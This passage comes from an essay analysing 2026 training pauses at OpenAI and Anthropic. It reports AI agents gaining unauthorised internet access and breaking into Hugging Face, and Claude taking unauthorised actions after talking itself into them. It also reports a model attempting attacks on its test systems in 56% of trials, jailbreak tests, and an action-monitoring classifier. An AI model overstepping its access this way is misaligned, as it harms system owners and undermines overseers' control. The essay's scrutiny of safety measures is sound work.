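OpenAI thus needed 25 days to go from saying that Astra might be capable of such attacks to saying that it was, even with the finished model available. OpenAI could not have forecast whether this particular model would manage them, and learned the answer only after creating it. Before 7 August, the company worked with Astra under weaker rules than it later considered necessary.

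### What happened to the held run

OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run for more than two weeks. Meanwhile, it trained and tested models on a smaller scale to study their behaviour, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. It restarted the run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. At the start of September, it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

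The hold lasted between ten days and about five and a half weeks, depending on whether it began with the announcement or right after the incident. It is also unclear whether the training run had started before the hold, because OpenAI called the run "planned" in August but wrote in September that it had "restarted" the run. If the run had already started, OpenAI also had partly trained weights to protect during the hold.

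OpenAI did not estimate in either announcement how much the run would add to its models' abilities, or state what results the smaller experiments had to produce before the large run could go ahead. The evidence that Astra was dangerous became stronger during the hold, and OpenAI resumed training four days before it announced that the model had reached the Critical level. The hold depended on the safeguards rather than the model's abilities, so stronger evidence of danger did not rule out resuming, but OpenAI alone decided when the safeguards were good enough.

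OpenAI published some of its evidence. When testers used tricks to get around the models' restrictions on hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also took the hardest tasks from the test behind the Hugging Face incident and gave models an apparent chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did.

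That is a large improvement, though OpenAI designed the second test around an incident it already knew about, and a capable model may recognise such a test. The results also describe Astra as it was in August. The run OpenAI held back was for future versions, and more RL can change how a model behaves, as it did in the run that contributed to the Hugging Face prototype.

OpenAI concluded that it could release Astra safely and planned to do so soon. At first, only a small group of testers would get its most advanced hacking abilities, and more users who work on defence would get them later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that OpenAI acknowledged the restrictions would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to find and repair their own weaknesses. In mid-November, OpenAI released a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra. The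 training run it had held back may well have contributed to this version, since OpenAI had intended that run for later versions of the model.

OpenAI delayed training again in September, after an internal model gained unauthorised access to the internet. Agents had earlier gained access in the same way as a first step towards breaking into Hugging Face. If the new controls were in place when the model did this, they did not block every route to the internet.

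### Anthropic's pause in reinforcement learning

Anthropic paused some RL after similar incidents with Claude. On 30 July it had reported three of the four break-ins that happened because Claude was mistakenly connected to the internet. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported another case from its own tests. The testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model used it to take a series of unauthorised actions.

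In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic blamed the incidents on poor operational security and two faults in its models. Claude had talked itself into believing that its actions were acceptable, which Anthropic calls motivated reasoning, and it had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both faults in documents published with earlier models, so the incidents made a known problem more urgent and did not require the company to predict anything.

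Anthropic paused its high-risk reinforcement learning (RL) for several weeks and stopped hacking tests of Claude, Darth Sahara (2026) reports in *Anthropic остановила кибериспытания Claude после несанкционированных действий моделей* on the Russian technology site iXBT. Anthropic also introduced a classifier that monitors a model's actions, immediately blocks suspicious ones and hands control to a person. Pausing RL made sense because this stage of training shapes what a model will do to get a high score.

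The day after OpenAI announced its slowdown, Anthropic's position was that its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might make such a pause necessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than two weeks later, Mills and Sabin (2026) recalled this position in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. Anthropic said it had made its changes over the previous month, so its pause may already have been under way when it was saying it didn't need one.

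Some people in the industry saw the summer pauses as a direct result of the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". In it, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had asked the US government to help create a way to slow frontier development if necessary. Altman's explanation in July suggests that the Hugging Face incident mattered more, at least for OpenAI's first pause. Roon, a popular commentator whom many believe to be an OpenAI researcher, welcomed the pauses but added, "Next time let's do it proactively" (Fortune, 2026).

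### Anthropic's delay before pretraining

In November, Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from that month to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei announced that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for these models than it had at the time. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision. Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

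When he announced the delay, Amodei did not estimate how capable the model would be or how much compute its training would take, and he did not say what would count as satisfactory progress. The decision shows only that Anthropic thought its existing security and alignment were not good enough for whatever the next model turned out to be.

In September, Amodei (2026) had come closer to a forecast in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as the one in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over the entire internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That window runs from March to September 2027, and a model that enters pretraining in January could well be finished by then. But Amodei was describing what AI in general might soon be able to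 do. He gave no probability and did not link the danger to a planned model.

Anthropic has forecasts for future models but kept METR from publishing them, so its decision to wait may be based partly on predictions that outsiders cannot see.

Anthropic didn't necessarily need to predict the model's capabilities precisely, because it was only delaying the model. It just had to believe that its next model would be more capable than its current ones, which is almost always true, and that six weeks of work would make training it noticeably safer. Staff can judge whether the work would help before the model exists, so a general safety standard is far easier to apply before pretraining than a limit on dangerous capabilities. But the company can still decide how strict the standard is.

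*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that detect misuse, which made some launches late. In recent months it had moved dozens of technical staff from capability research to alignment, security and safeguards, and it was now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capability researchers. The company had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, but it suggests that the systems needed a lot of work before they stored more valuable model weights.

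### Safety delay or ordinary scheduling

Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic would really have started in November. A commenter called Archimedes raised this question under StanislavKrym's (2026) LessWrong post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic might just have finished pretraining other models, and it would then naturally spend the next weeks and the available compute on post-training them. In that case, a six-week gap would be an ordinary part of the cycle, and the company would lose nothing by calling it a safety measure.

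Jacob Young replied that someone inside Anthropic would probably expose a false claim this public. Another commenter, Afterimage, thought the company would be foolish to sacrifice people's trust for such a small gain. Both replies are somewhat persuasive, because many employees presumably know roughly when a large run is supposed to begin. But neither reply helps if the plan was vague, because employees would have no schedule to check the claim against.

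RogerDearnaley pointed instead to the other sacrifices Anthropic was making, especially the transfer of researchers. This is better evidence that the company is serious, because it would be unlikely to move some of its best capability researchers just to make a routine gap in training look good. But it does not prove that the run would otherwise have started in November.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that are not obvious. A chip shortage could be one such circumstance. Demand for Anthropic's compute has historically exceeded its capacity, so a company in its position might delay a large training run to serve customers and also sincerely welcome the extra time for safety work.

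Better records could settle the question. If Anthropic had told a government beforehand when it planned to start training, as Belfield suggests developers should, officials could now check whether the date had changed. Regular figures on the company's chip use would show whether the chips had been ready for a large run in November. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees and may be able to find out what the original plan was.

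### How much six weeks achieves

Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic is three months ahead of a rival, a six-week delay uses up almost half of its lead. He puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, so the delay could use up about 12% to 23% of it.

Anthropic may lose less than this if its rivals are slowing down too. RogerDearnaley estimates that safety problems in the autumn delayed OpenAI by about the same amount of time. Google DeepMind showed no clear sign of slowing down. According to Constantin, the day before Amodei's essay, it attributed a leap in the performance of its Gemini models to AI's help in improving itself.

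Using its model, the AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. If METR's time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a full six-week setback would shorten the longest horizon on any later date by about 23%, compared with less than 2% for a setback of 2 to 3 days.

The estimate is so low mainly because Anthropic is delaying one pretraining run while its research continues. If better algorithms triple training efficiency every year, they improve it by about 14% in six weeks. The January run can use those improvements, so it should produce a somewhat better model than a November run with the same compute would have. Researchers can also use the chips for experiments in the meantime. A pretraining delay holds back a particular product much more than the field, so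 Amodei and Lifland can both be right about the size of the delay.

Counting only the few days also leaves out the delay's stated purpose, which was to protect the next model's weights and improve its alignment. In the decision tree from the section on deciding early, training a model with a 20% chance of being dangerous was worth only 0.4. Halving the chance that a withheld model leaks, from 5% to 2.5%, would double that to 0.8. Reducing the chance that the model is dangerous to 15% would raise it to about 2. The numbers are invented, but they show that a six-week delay could be well worth it even if capabilities arrive almost as early as they would have without it.

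It is much less certain that six weeks is long enough for improvements of that size. Anthropic has cited RAND's conclusion that nobody can currently stop the most capable state hackers, and a few weeks will not change that. There is more reason for hope about alignment. Amodei argued in September that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that researchers could learn little from them about controlling powerful ones. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive people and attack computers, so researchers can learn from them during a delay without training the next model.

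He thought that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for alignment. Anthropic would need about nine six-week delays to gain one year, even if each delay postponed those levels by the full six weeks. If Lifland's estimate is roughly right, it would need more than a hundred. Amodei hopes to gain most of the time by getting other developers and governments to slow down together. He says Anthropic would stop altogether only if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China.
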